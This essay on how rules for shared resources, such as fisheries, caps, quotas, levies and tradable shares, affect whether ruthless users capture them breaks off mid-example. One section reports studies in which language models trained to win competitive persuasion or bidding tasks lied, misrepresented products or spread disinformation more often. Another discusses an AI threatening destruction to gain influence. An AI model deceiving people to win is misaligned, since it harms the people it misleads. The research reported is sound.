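# Rules that keep the most ruthless competitors from taking over shared resources

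## What is the problem these rules are meant to solve?

A common-pool resource is one that is hard to fence off, and whatever one user takes leaves less for the rest. Fishing grounds, grazing land and underground water are the usual examples. These resources have a long history of overuse, and for about seventy years economists, ecologists and political scientists have argued over which rules prevent it.

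A village that shares groundwater can illustrate most of the terms. Suppose a hundred households draw on the same supply. If anyone may sink a well and pump at will, the village has open access: anyone may take from the resource and nobody holds a secure share. The village could set a cap, a limit on the total that all users together may take, at ten million litres a summer. It could then divide the cap into quotas, each the part that belongs to one user, of a hundred thousand litres per household, perhaps with permission to sell the surplus. Once households can sell, a rich one could in time buy up most of the water. To prevent this, the village could set a share ceiling, a limit on how much of the total quota one holder may own or control, at, say, five per cent. Or it could use an input limit, a limit on the means of taking, and allow one small pump per house instead of limiting litres.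 Input limits appeal largely because an inspector can count pumps more easily than measure litres.

### How open access wastes a resource

In the summer of 1951, the Canadian economist H. Scott Gordon surveyed the fishing industry of Prince Edward Island for a government board. According to Parent, Mouysset and colleagues (2024), in *Building Integrated Models in Environmental and Natural Resource Economics*, he found that landings had not risen in years, although the number of traps and fishermen had grown substantially, and that the fishermen earned little. Gordon (1954) gave a general explanation in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*. He argued that most of what people call depletion or overexploitation occurs because the sea yields no economic rent, meaning no surplus over the cost of fishing.

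His algebra is short. Let *P* be the fish population, *E* the fishing effort, *L* the catch (measured so that one unit sells for one unit of money) and *C* the total cost. Gordon wrote:

- *P* = *a* − *bL*: the population is *a* without fishing, and the catch reduces it.
- *L* = *cEP*: the catch depends on both effort and fish.
- *C* = *qE*: each unit of effort costs *q*.

The first two equations combine to *L* = *acE*/(1 + *bcE*). More effort always brings in more fish, but each extra unit adds less than the one before.

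In a simple example, each boat in a fishery costs 10 to run, and the catch of *E* boats is worth 40*E*/(1 + *E*/10). Ten boats then land fish worth 200 at a cost of 100, and the surplus of 100 is the largest this fishery can produce. An eleventh boat would raise the value of the total catch by about 9.5, which is less than the 10 it costs to run. But its owner has no reason to consider the total, because he gets an equal share of the catch, worth about 19, and clears about 9. The other ten owners lose about 9.5 between them. Others join for the same reason until there are thirty boats, when the catch is worth 300 and costs 300. Karpoff (2021) quotes Gordon's line "This is why fishermen are not wealthy" in *The Tragedy of ‘The Tragedy of the Commons’*.

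In this example, the stock is half its unfished size with ten boats and a quarter with thirty. No finite number of boats brings it to zero in Gordon's equations, partly because they contain very little biology. According to Parent and colleagues, the model lacked a substantial account of how fish populations grow until the biologist Milner Schaefer added one in 1957. Gordon was studying a loss of value, which can be total even when plenty of fish remain.

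The ecologist Garrett Hardin gave the problem its famous name in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), which describes a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds one animal keeps all the proceeds from its sale, a gain of nearly +1. The animal also causes overgrazing, but all the herdsmen share that damage, so he bears only a fraction of −1. With fifty herdsmen, his share of the damage is 0.02. Even if the damage were five times the gain, his share would be a tenth of what he earns, and he would still add the animal. Every herdsman has the same incentive, and Hardin concluded that "Freedom in a commons brings ruin to all."

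Hardin found the same logic on a shopping street in Leominster, Massachusetts. One Christmas the town covered its parking meters with plastic bags and offered free parking. He pointed out that this restored open access to the spaces just when demand for them was highest.

Hardin's essay was really about human population growth, but readers now largely ignore its case for compulsory limits on births. Karpoff's deeper objection is that Hardin got the cause wrong. Hardin blamed freedom in a world of limited capacity, whereas Gordon blamed the lack of an exclusive right to the fish. Without such a right, even two boats can start a wasteful race, but if somebody holds it, heavy demand does little harm. A herdsman would also stop adding animals once the next one no longer paid for itself, which may happen well before the grass is gone.

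American fisheries policy offers a rough test, though it is only a single case. In 1976 the United States claimed exclusive fishing rights out to 200 miles, and supporters expected stocks to recover once the foreign fleets had left. Overfishing continued because, according to Karpoff, most of these waters stayed open to any American boat. Hardin came to much the same view in a later encyclopedia entry, Econlib's *The Tragedy of the Commons*, where he wrote that the 200-mile zones had merely shrunk the commons to the size of a nation.

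A second correction is that Gordon and Hardin both wrote about "common" resources when they meant open access. *Correcting the Whimsies of US Fisheries Policy*, an article in the agricultural economics magazine Choices, accuses both of missing the difference between property that a group owns together and a resource that nobody owns. The economists Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop had made the same point in 1975. They summarized the prevailing theory as "everybody's property is nobody's property" and answered that institutions of shared ownership had managed natural resources usefully since prehistory. If thirty families hold a pasture jointly and turn away the thirty-first, the pasture is not open access. Elinor Ostrom later won a Nobel Prize largely for showing how often such groups succeed. The herdsman's arithmetic is sound where nobody can exclude or restrain anyone, but not every shared resource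 is in that position.

### Ruin and capture

The discussion so far has been about what happens to the resource and its value, which is a separate question from who ends up with it. Ruin means the resource is destroyed, while capture means it survives but goes to whoever sacrificed most to get it.

Two US government biologists, Gilbert and O'Malley, described the problem of capture in Alaska's salmon canneries as early as 1919. In a report that Karpoff quotes, they wrote that a canner acting alone could not save fish for spawning, because "his competitors will thankfully accept and place in cans" whatever he spared.

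Hardin saw this too, though he emphasized it less. He argued that taxes have to be compulsory because voluntary ones "would favor the conscienceless". In his encyclopedia entry for Econlib, he split the process into two stages. A single "nonangel" first gains an advantage over neighbours who hold back. Some of those neighbours then see that they are losing out and stop holding back too. In this account, capture comes first and leads to ruin.

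In the blog post *Meditations on Moloch*, Scott Alexander (2014) uses the name of a demon from an Allen Ginsberg poem for situations that everybody hates and nobody can leave. *Moloch*, a wiki entry by Ruby and Ravid, quotes the core of his argument. When a chance arises in some competition to give up another value for an advantage, "Those who take it prosper. Those who don’t take it die out."

Alexander's best worked example is a lake with a thousand fish farms. Each farm would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each produces waste that lowers every farm's earnings by $1 a month, so with no controls they all earn nothing. A filter that costs $300 a month removes one farm's waste. If all thousand farms run filters, each earns $700. Then one farmer, Steve, switches his off. He earns $999 and the others earn $699. Others copy him, and once four hundred filters are off, Steve earns $600,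 less than he did when everyone filtered, and the farmers still running filters earn $300.

A farmer without a filter earns $300 a month more than a farmer with one, whatever the lake's condition. The lake's condition determines how much farmers can earn, while the price of the filter determines the gap between them, so a rule can change one without changing the other. Suppose an authority capped the waste by letting the first hundred farms to apply run without filters and requiring the other nine hundred to keep theirs. The lake would stay healthy for good, but the hundred would earn $900 a month and the rest $600. The farmers who were quickest to give up their filters would have a permanent advantage.

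Capture of this kind produces a lasting shift in who holds the resource only when some users will not or cannot copy the others. If every farmer copies Steve, none gains on the rest and all are poorer, which is the usual conclusion of Alexander's argument. In Gordon's model, the difference between users enters through the cost of effort, *q*. A skipper who ignores the danger to his crew has a lower *q*, so he keeps fishing when catches are so small that a careful skipper would stop. How large a share he gains this way depends on the form of the contest.

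In *Moloch Hasn't Won*, Zvi (2019) answers Alexander with a list of things that competition has failed to destroy. Plenty of employers pay above the minimum wage, most countries keep military budgets to a reasonable part of the economy, and most communities get most of their members to pitch in. The list is fair evidence that such destruction isn't inevitable. Alexander had already acknowledged some restraints on the process, including spare resources, physical limits, the need to please customers and enforced agreements. Several of Zvi's examples seem to be results of those restraints. The list doesn't show what happens where the restraints are weak, and an open-access fishery has few of them.

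### What competitors give up

Users can sacrifice anything they care about, or ought to, if it makes them less competitive. On a fishing boat, the obvious example is the crew's safety, which a skipper risks when he sails into a gale because the season closes on Friday. Crews also lose rest, and the fish are of lower quality when nobody has time to bleed and ice them. Skippers may stop waiting for a stock to be surveyed before they fish it, or start setting their nets across their rivals'. Sometimes the skipper bears the loss himself, and sometimes he passes it to the crew or nearby boats.

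A ruthless user is one who minds such losses little, and a careful user is one who minds them a great deal. Both words describe behaviour, whatever the motive. One skipper sails into the gale from greed, another because the bank will otherwise take the boat, and a third because he sincerely believes he would look after the fishing ground better than his rivals would, but all three take the fish. Ruby and Ravid give an example without a villain, in which scientists spend ever more time on grant applications because their peers do, and end up with no more money and less time for science.

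Skill is different from ruthlessness. A skipper who lands more fish because he knows the currents has sacrificed nothing, and his larger share is not capture. But skill and ruthlessness can be hard to tell apart from the quay, because both let a boat fish cheaply. This makes it difficult to write rules against ruthlessness as such.

### What a rule can and cannot fix

A limit on use can save a shared resource without ending the race for it. Karpoff gives the example of restricting the number of animals on Hardin's pasture. The grass may recover, but as long as no herdsman has an exclusive right to any of it, each will still spend effort getting his animals to the best patches first and keeping them there longer than they need. Hardin described the same result at sea in his Econlib entry. When governments fixed the total catch or the number of fishing days, each crew had to catch its fish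 before the others did, which led to a vast overinvestment in boats. According to Karpoff, limiting the number of licensed boats works somewhat better. Licence holders still compete for each fish, but a single boat cannot fully replace the effort of the boats kept out, so the fishery keeps some of its value.

A shared resource can also be ruined without any competitor gaining an advantage. If a village allowed every herdsman the same number of animals but set that number too high, overgrazing would kill the pasture.

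Hardin's remarks on national parks show that limiting the total use of a resource still leaves open who gets to use it. Yosemite Valley can hold only so many visitors, and he listed several ways of choosing them: sell the parks, auction the right to enter, admit people on merit, hold a lottery, or let them queue. Any of these could protect the valley equally well, but an auction would favor the rich and a queue would favor people with time to spare. Hardin thought all of them objectionable but insisted that society choose one. Near the end of the essay he wrote, "Injustice is preferable to total ruin." That ranking is defensible, but it makes the allocation a side issue. If the winners are the users who care least about the resource or about other people, the allocation also gives them the most say over the resource later on.

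Besides caps, quotas, ceilings and input limits, there are two other tools. One is a tax or charge, which Hardin liked because it forbids nothing. A parking meter, for example, lets a driver stay as long as he wants but charges more for each further hour. The other is self-government, in which the users write and enforce the rules themselves.

| Tool | What it limits | Examples of use |
|---|---|---|
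| Cap | The total that all users take | Total catch limits in sea fisheries |
| Quota | One user's part of the total | Fixed numbers of animals per herdsman on old English commons; tradable catch quotas for Pacific halibut; warship tonnage under the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty |
| Share ceiling | The part of all quota that one holder may own or control | Alaska's halibut fishery |
| Input limit | The means of taking | Rules on boat length, nets and fishing days in US fisheries; export controls on AI chips |
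| Tax or charge | Nothing directly; it raises the price of taking more | Parking meters, road tolls |
| Self-government | Whatever the users agree on | Salmon fisheries of Pacific Northwest tribes |

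## When does giving up other values win a larger share?

How much a ruthless user gains depends on how effort determines shares in the contest. Suppose two skippers fish the same ground, and each one's share of the catch equals his share of the total effort, measured in hours at sea in dangerous weather. For each skipper, *c* is how much he minds the danger of each hour. The careful skipper (user 1) has a high *c* and the ruthless one (user 2) has a low *c*.

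### A contest between two users

Let the whole catch be worth 1, and let *e*₁ and *e*₂ be the two efforts.

- User 1's payoff is *e*₁/(*e*₁ + *e*₂) − *c*₁*e*₁. User 2's is the same with the numbers swapped.
- User 1 stops adding hours when one more would bring in exactly what it costs him, which happens when *e*₂/(*e*₁ + *e*₂)² = *c*₁.
- User 2 stops when *e*₁/(*e*₁ + *e*₂)² = *c*₂.

Dividing the first condition by the second gives *e*₂/*e*₁ = *c*₁/*c*₂, so a skipper who minds the danger half as much as the other puts in twice the hours. User 2's share is therefore *c*₁/(*c*₁ + *c*₂). Adding the conditions gives a total effort of 1/(*c*₁ + *c*₂). Each skipper's costs then equal the product of the two shares, so his payoff is his own share squared.

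With *c*₁ = 1 and *c*₂ = 0.5, the ruthless skipper takes two thirds of the catch. His payoff is 0.44 and the careful skipper's is 0.11. Their effort uses up the remaining 0.44. The careful skipper could get half the catch by working as many hours as his rival, but he minds those hours so much that his payoff would fall to 0.06, leaving him worse off than with a third of the catch.

Other contests give other results, even with the same two costs:

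| Contest | Careful user | Ruthless user |
|---|---|---|
| A lottery, in which effort makes no difference | 50% | 50% |
| Shares follow the square root of effort | 41% | 59% |
| Shares follow effort | 33% | 67% |
| The user with the most effort takes everything | Wins 25% of the time | Wins 75% of the time |
| Shares follow effort, and a second ruthless user joins | 0% | 50% each |

In the last row, two ruthless skippers push the total effort so high that even the careful skipper's first hour would earn him no more than it costs, so he stays in port. Against only one ruthless skipper, he would have kept a third of the catch.

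### Small advantages over many rounds

If winners can reinvest what they win, a much smaller advantage is enough. Suppose ruthless users start with 1% of some resource and grow their holding by 10% a period, while everyone else grows theirs by 9%. The ratio of the ruthless users' holding to everyone else's starts at 1/99 and rises by a factor of 1.10/1.09 each period, so they hold half the resource after about 500 periods. If the growth rates are 100% and 90%, they hold half after about 90 periods.

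Five hundred years is a long time for a fishery, but the same process would be much faster for anything that copies itself quickly. The philosopher Nick Bostrom applies this reasoning to the human future in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), where he imagines that people can copy their minds into software. The copies could double in number within days, and at one doubling a day, 90 periods would take three months.

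In his first scenario, "mindless outsourcers", these software minds start buying skills they used to have themselves. A mind rents arithmetic from a specialist module, then language, then decisions about its own life. Those that prefer to keep their own abilities lose out to more efficient rivals. The result could be a rich and highly capable society in which nobody is conscious. In the second scenario, "all work and no fun", the workers remain conscious but do nothing but drudgery, because humor, art, friendship and play no longer help anyone compete.

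Bostrom used the scenarios to weaken the assumption that evolution tends toward things worth having, not to predict either outcome. They work well enough for that purpose, since they depend only on the things people value using resources and bringing none in.

Bostrom also separated two senses of "outcompeted". Careful agents may lose their resources and die out, or they may survive, perhaps in undiminished numbers, but hold an ever smaller fraction of the total. The users growing at 9% are outcompeted only in the second sense, since they get richer every period. Bostrom still considers this a disaster, because the others have taken space and matter that could have been put to better use. But he concedes that the faster group may also add to the total, so the careful could end up with more than they would have had alone. This argument is weaker for a fishing ground, where one boat's extra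 fish mostly come out of another's catch.

### Races that everyone would stop, and races that one side enjoys

In his talk *Can goodness compete?*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) argues that writers on this subject, including Alexander, conflate two problems. One is the negative-sum race, which leaves every competitor worse off than they would be under some available alternative. In an arms race, for example, both sides would rather have smaller arsenals and save the money. The solution is coordination, which everyone wants, though it may be hard to achieve.

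The skippers are in such a race. If they agreed to stay in port in bad weather, they would save the 0.44 that they now spend on effort. Each would accept any deal worth more to him than what he gets from racing, which is 0.44 for the ruthless skipper and 0.11 for the careful one. If they divide the saving equally, the ruthless skipper again gets exactly two thirds and the careful one gets one third. The agreement ends the wasted effort, but the ruthless skipper keeps his larger share because each bargains from what he would get without a deal.

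Carlsmith takes a larger example from the economist Robin Hanson, whose *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) models a wave of settlers spreading from star to star. Each colony grows for a while and then launches "seeds", small craft that found new colonies. Hanson assumes open access, meaning that whoever reaches an unclaimed star first gets it, because ownership would be hard to enforce against craft moving at a good fraction of the speed of light. Colonies that launch too late, or whose seeds fly too slowly, fall behind the leading edge, so eventually only behavior that keeps up remains there.

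Colonies keep up with a stable leading edge at a heavy loss, since on average only one of all the seeds each colony launches survives to found another. If colonies there could regularly do better, some would use the surplus to go faster, and the edge would move ahead until the surplus was gone. Gordon's fishing boats compete away their profits in much the same way. Even here the ruin is only partial, and Hanson compares it to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling but leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched.

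Hanson's model doesn't fit neatly under Carlsmith's first heading, though, because selection also shapes what the settlers want, and those at the front end up valuing whatever keeps them there. Early settlers might all agree to slow down, but their distant descendants might see no reason to. Hanson (2008) later wrote that the mix of "personalities" among our descendants depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era, which suggests that an agreement has to come before selection has changed what they want.

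Carlsmith's second problem is that some competitors would never sign an agreement to hold back. He describes "locust-like" agents, which value the consumption itself. An agent that wants to fill the universe with paperclips needs some matter left at the end, so it would agree to stop burning galaxies for speed. A locust would burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster, and nobody can offer it anything it would prefer. In the skippers' contest, a locust is a skipper whose *c* has fallen to zero or below. His share approaches the whole catch, and he gains nothing he cares about from an agreement to save effort.

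Carlsmith leaves open the possibility that a locust world would have some value. Locusts would need intelligence to build spaceships and solve new problems, and they might be conscious. He is less hopeful about kindness, because cooperation may reward being nice only to the strong. He concludes that the best futures probably require some limits on competition, but the power needed to impose them frightens him too.

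### Can careful agents copy ruthless ones?

The locust is Carlsmith's main counterexample to the strategy-stealing assumption, the claim that agents with good values can copy any strategy others use and so suffer no lasting disadvantage. The term comes from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), he supposes that AI systems with goals of their own hold 1% of the world's resources and humans hold 99%. If the humans form 99 groups that each compete as well as the AI, all hundred competitors are in the same position and can expect equal influence, so humans would keep their 99%. The influence has to be "flexible", meaning that people can decide later what to do with it, because they don't yet know what they want in the long run.

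Christiano lists eleven ways this could fail, and several are forms of ruthlessness. A reckless agent can take risks with the world that others won't. An agent with 1% of the resources could threaten to destroy everything unless it gets half, and the majority can't usefully make the same threat back. People also want things besides influence over the far future. If they put only a tenth of their resources toward that influence while an AI with 1% of the resources puts in everything, the AI gets around 10% of the influence instead of 1%.

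Christiano calls this last effect a one-time advantage. That seems right if people set the tenth aside at the start and leave it to grow. If they draw on it every year for schools and holidays, they grow more slowly every year, and the loss compounds as it does for the users growing at 9%.

He concludes that the assumption "isn't really true" but is close enough to reason with. He adds that a majority seldom has to copy a bad strategy when it can stop the minority from using it. Wei Dai, a frequent critic of his, replied under the essay that humans make mistakes an ideal strategist wouldn't, such as failing to understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it. Dai also doubted that a one-time loss is minor, since it could still destroy much of the future's value.

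The case for optimism is stronger for space, because a civilization can expand first and act on its good values later. If it wants to create happy lives, it can expand as fast as its most ruthless rivals and start creating those lives only when there is nothing left to claim. Until then, its ships need to carry only some extra instructions, which add very little to the data they must carry anyway. If the extra load slowed them by one part in a trillion, after ten billion light years they would trail their rivals by less than four light-days. Error-correcting codes could keep the instructions intact on the way. Since the universe is expanding, only a limited number of galaxies are within reach, so the race ends before such a small delay can matter.

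The growth example supports the point about time. After 100 periods of growing at 10% while everyone else grows at 9%, the ruthless minority's share has risen from 1% to only about 2.5%. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, notes that Hanson's settlers make short hops, so selection acts on them over many generations, whereas settlers who travel very long distances in one go pass through few generations and use limited resources.

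This argument works for values about outcomes, such as how many happy lives there eventually are, but not for values about conduct. An agent that refuses to lie or conquer has to refuse during the race, and Carlsmith counts such scruples among the ways strategy-stealing fails. He also lists caution and a concern for frail humans, who need protection throughout the race, just as a skipper has to keep his crew safe during the season.

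Keeping pace with the locusts also doesn't save what they reach first. How much that is depends partly on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in space. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk thought there was about an 80% chance that defenders have it, and so expected unrestrained locusts to reduce the future's value by roughly 20%. Carlsmith, who says he isn't an expert on the physics, was surprised at how confident people are about this.

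### When good conduct pays

Unlike the values discussed so far, some lower *c* instead of raising it. A skipper whose crew trusts him may get better hands for the same wage, and an honest fish merchant gets repeat customers. In the contest, a careful user whose values lower *c* has the larger share.

Bostrom considers a biological version of this hope. Dancing, jokes and poetry may have survived because they are costly signals, which are hard for the unfit to fake, like a peacock's tail. He doubts that they will last on that basis, because professional lenders already rely more on bank statements than on a borrower's Rolex, and advanced minds might let an auditor inspect them directly. Some costly signals also aren't worth having, such as the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl in the American Northwest, in which rival chiefs destroyed vast amounts of wealth.

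He is also skeptical that markets would protect good values by letting people pay for what they care about. Property rights may fail, and they don't cover unclaimed resources. Values may drift over generations. And a world with thriving, playful people is a public good, so each person who wants it has a reason to let others pay. His remedies include taxes on the more ruthless ways of living, under a single authority at the highest level.

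Bostrom concedes that alliances could protect some careful agents. Unlike plants competing for the same soil, intelligent agents can make treaties, and advanced ones might be able to commit themselves permanently and prove it. If war broke out, rival coalitions would compete for members, and some careful agents could join the winning side with their safety guaranteed. He regards this as a wasteful and risky way for them to survive. The possibility weakens the simple ecological argument that the less efficient competitor must disappear, but it helps only those careful agents whom somebody powerful wants as allies.

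### Experiments with AI models

El and Zou (2025) ran a contest of this kind with language models in *Moloch's Bargain*. They trained two small models, from the Qwen and Llama families, to sell products, win votes and attract readers. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote competing messages, and 20 simulated people, all played by another AI model, said which they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the message most of them preferred. In a second version, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message. A separate AI model checked the messages for harmful content.

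These are the results for text feedback. The win rate is against the untrained version of the same model, so 50% means no improvement.

| Task and model | Win rate after training | Harmful content | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
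| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The paper's most striking figure comes from the last Qwen row, where disinformation rose 188.6% while engagement rose 7.5%. Llama's disinformation fell on the same task. El and Zou also measured populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behavior, and by their count harm rose in nine of ten cases, even though they had told the models to stay truthful.

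The paper's abstract makes the trade-off look clearer than it was. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two numbers come from different training methods. Its election figures also combine one model's gain in votes with the other model's rise in disinformation.

Deception also probably doesn't explain the extra sales. Llama's trained pitches won 55.9% of the time, but only 2.6% of them contained misrepresentation. Even if all of those had won, they would explain only about 1.3 of the 5.9 percentage points above 50%. Qwen's pitches became more misleading but won hardly any more often than before. El and Zou also showed pairs of product descriptions to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's in 520 of 925 comparisons, so the training did make the model more persuasive. But it seems more likely that the model picked up some lies while learning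 to sell than that it sold more because of them.

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) found that rewarding a model only for changing people's beliefs made it substantially more misaligned, because the reward didn't distinguish honest persuasion from dishonest persuasion. When the researchers combined guidance on strategy, a better starting model and a reward that took honesty into account, the model could become both more honest and more persuasive, so much of the sacrifice of other values was unnecessary, at least in that experiment.

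Lying did seem to help models win an auction-like contest. *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In each of 50 scenarios, two bidders competed for a contract, and the client saw only the bidders' claims about themselves. Permission to lie didn't help at first. In one pairing, the win rate was 80% without permission and 66% with it. But once the models could reflect on a contest and revise their strategy, one model's win rate rose from 12% to 56%, and it lied more often as it improved. Strategies built on honesty often failed outside the situation where the model had developed them.

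Those results come from a single round of revision, so they only weakly support the paper's claim that deception is an evolutionarily stable strategy. The client also never found out who had lied, so liars faced no consequences later.

A longer-running simulation gives a milder picture. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), AI agents ran competing businesses and wrote to one another, and 12.6% of their 2,583 emails were misaligned, mostly because they contained false factual claims. Nobody had prompted the agents to mislead. They did it more when their stock was low and after receiving a misaligned email. The response to misaligned emails resembles the second stage of Hardin's account, where the neighbours stop holding back too. The share of misaligned emails fell over time, and the more capable models were neither more nor less likely to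 mislead.

The most direct evidence on who wins comes from *MemeEconomy* (Arman, 2026), in which ten models acted as investors choosing internet memes to promote. The models picked harmful content 15 percentage points more often on average when their economic survival was at stake. But the ethical agents finished higher overall in competitive tournaments.

The simulated moderators in that experiment removed harmful posts, but the agents kept choosing harmful content at elevated rates in later rounds. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) reviews a series of studies in which AI agents behave worse when honesty conflicts with profit, and argues that researchers have mostly diagnosed the behavior or tried to fix the model. A marketplace operator usually can't retrain the agents that trade there, but it controls what they gain by lying.

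## Which kinds of rule change who gets the resource?

An authority that cannot make a skipper more careful can still change what he gains by racing. In the earlier contest, the ruthless skipper minds each dangerous hour half as much as the careful one (*c*₁ = 1 and *c*₂ = 0.5). Without any rule, the ruthless skipper takes two thirds of a catch worth 1.

### The two skippers under different rules

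Suppose the authority caps the catch at half its old level. The prize falls to 0.5, and each skipper works half as many hours as before. Their shares stay at one third and two thirds.

With secure equal quotas, each skipper owns half the catch and can take it whenever he likes, so an extra hour in a gale earns him nothing. The race ends and each makes 0.5, provided they can fill their quotas in fair weather and nobody poaches. Both are better off, but the careful skipper gains far more because the ruthless one was already making 0.44.

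The authority could instead hand out quotas in proportion to past catches, a practice called grandfathering. This also ends the race, and each skipper gains 0.22 compared with racing. But the ruthless skipper owns two thirds of the catch for as long as the quotas last, even if he never sails into another gale. Grandfathering can also intensify the race before the quotas are set. If both skippers know that this year's catches will fix their quotas for the next ten years, they are competing for eleven years of catches at once, and in this model they will use up 44% of the total value.

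A levy on effort changes the shares without setting them directly. If the levy adds 0.5 to each skipper's cost per hour, their costs become 1.5 and 1, and the ruthless skipper's share falls to 60%. A levy of 5 would cut it to 52%. A tax on the fish doesn't change the shares because, like the cap, it shrinks the prize for both skippers in the same proportion.

| Rule | Careful skipper's share | Ruthless skipper's share | Careful skipper's payoff | Ruthless skipper's payoff | Used up in the race |
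|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 67% | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Cap at half the catch | 33% | 67% | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Equal quotas | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Grandfathered quotas | 33% | 67% | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Levy of 0.5 per hour | 40% | 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Tax of half the catch's value | 33% | 67% | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

The hourly levy also raises 0.20, and the tax on fish raises 0.50. The ruthless skipper loses 0.08 under the hourly levy if the authority keeps the money, but if the authority divides it equally, he ends up with 0.46, slightly more than he made by racing.

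### When the ruthless user refuses equal quotas

The ruthless skipper's payoff from racing is the square of his share of the catch. It is more than half the catch when his share is above about 71%, which happens when *c*₂/*c*₁ is below √2 − 1 (about 0.41). For example, a skipper who minds the danger a quarter as much as his rival takes 80% of the catch and gets a payoff of 0.64. Equal quotas would lower his payoff to 0.50, so he will oppose them, although they would raise the careful skipper's payoff from 0.04 to 0.50.

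He would accept any quota above 0.64, and the careful skipper would accept any above 0.04, so there is plenty of room for a deal, though not an equal one. A user who gains more from the race can demand a larger quota in return for ending it.

Real fisheries show the same pattern, though the fishers differ mostly in skill rather than ruthlessness. *Inequality and Conservation on the Local Commons* (Dayton-Johnson and Bardhan, 1996) summarizes a study of Texas shrimp fishing by Johnson and Libecap. Equal quotas there would bring every fisher the same gain, but more productive fishers would lose more, so the best fishers may end up worse off and oppose the quotas. *The distributional impact of common-pool resource regulations* (Ambec and Sebi, 2010) reaches a similar result in a model with many fishers whose costs differ. Those with the lowest costs gain least from equal quotas, and they lose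 if the quotas reduce fishing enough.

*The Efficiency Gains from Coordinating Use of a Shared Resource*, by Deacon, Parker and Costello, describes a more direct test, a voluntary cooperative that operated in the salmon fishery at Chignik, Alaska, from 2002 to 2004. The regulator set aside part of the catch for the cooperative's members, who managed it together and shared the profit. Permit holders who didn't join could keep racing to catch the rest. If fewer than 85% of the hundred permit holders joined, the cooperative got 90% of an equal share of the catch for each member, and above that level it got a full equal share for each.

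In the first two years, 77 fishers joined the cooperative, which left the 23 independents with almost 31% of the catch, or about 1.3% each. In 2004 membership rose to 87, and the 13 remaining independents had 13%, an equal share of 1% each. Deacon and colleagues' model predicts that the most skilled fishers will stay out, and an equal share is a poor deal for fishers who used to catch much more. Two independents sued, and the Alaska Supreme Court overturned the arrangement.

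Deacon and colleagues estimate that the cooperative raised the fishery's profits by at least a third. Its most efficient members fished close to port while the others stayed at home. The gain was large enough to compensate everyone, and the researchers conclude that a somewhat smaller allocation to the cooperative could have left no fisher worse off. Equal division made the reform vulnerable. A government with enough power can impose equal quotas without anyone's consent, but it may still have to defend them in court or at the next election.

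### What trading does

Secure quotas stop the race for the fish, but a ruthless skipper can still earn more if his methods make each fish cheaper to catch. Suppose two skippers each hold the quota for half of a catch worth 1. The careful skipper maintains his boat and rests his crew, so he spends 0.3 for every 1 he earns from fish, while the ruthless one spends 0.1. If they don't trade quota, the careful skipper makes a profit of 0.35 and the ruthless one makes 0.45.

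If the law lets the skippers trade quota, the ruthless one can offer 0.8 per unit. The careful skipper would make a profit of only 0.7 per unit by fishing his quota himself, so he sells all of it. He ends up with 0.40 and his rival with 0.50. Both gain from the trade, and the ruthless skipper now takes the whole catch.

Tradable fishing quota goes to whoever can pay the most for it, whether skill or ruthlessness keeps their costs low. A fisher who sells his quota is at least paid, unlike one who loses fish to competitors in a race to catch them. But he can be paid only if he received quota to begin with, and his crew and the next generation of skippers get nothing from the sale.

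Ambec and Sebi's model has the same outcome on a larger scale. When fishers start with equal quotas they can trade, those with low costs buy more until they are fishing at full capacity, and those with high costs sell out and stop fishing. Equal quotas without trade keep everyone in the fishery and narrow the differences in profit. With trade, those differences stay as wide as under open access among the fishers who remain, but more of the fishers are better off than they were under open access, for the same total effort. An entry fee whose proceeds go to the fishers who quit produces the same profits as tradable quotas, so charging a fee instead of allowing trade doesn't avoid the problem.

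Regulators add share ceilings to keep such sales from concentrating quota among one or a few owners, as has happened to varying degrees in real fisheries. A holder with most of the quota can push down crews' pay and has the most influence when the rules are revised. With a ceiling of 60%, the ruthless skipper could buy only a fifth of his rival's quota. At the same price, the two would make 0.36 and 0.46. The ceiling would reduce their combined earnings by 0.08 compared with unrestricted trade.

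A ceiling limits how much one holder can have, whether he is careful or ruthless. Twenty ruthless owners with 5% each would comply with a ceiling of 5% and leave nothing for careful users. A regulator who wants to keep careful users in the fishery needs a rule that makes it cheaper to be careful or more expensive to be careless, such as a safety standard that every boat has to meet. In the example, a standard that raised the ruthless skipper's costs to 0.3 would remove his reason to buy.

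### When a cap beats a tax

An authority that knows all the costs can use either a tax or a cap to reduce total use to the same level. Economists still tended to prefer the tax. In *Prices vs. Quantities*, Weitzman (1974) thought this preference had little basis in theory and asked which tool does less damage when the authority is wrong about costs.

Suppose an authority wants factories to keep waste out of a river. At its target level of cleaning, it expects the last tonne removed to cost 10 and bring a benefit of 10. In fact, that tonne is equally likely to cost 8 or 12, and each further tonne costs 1 more than the one before. If the authority orders the factories to meet the target, they remove the same amount whatever the cost. If it charges them 10 for each tonne they release, they remove 2 tonnes more than the target if that tonne costs 8 and 2 tonnes fewer if it costs 12.

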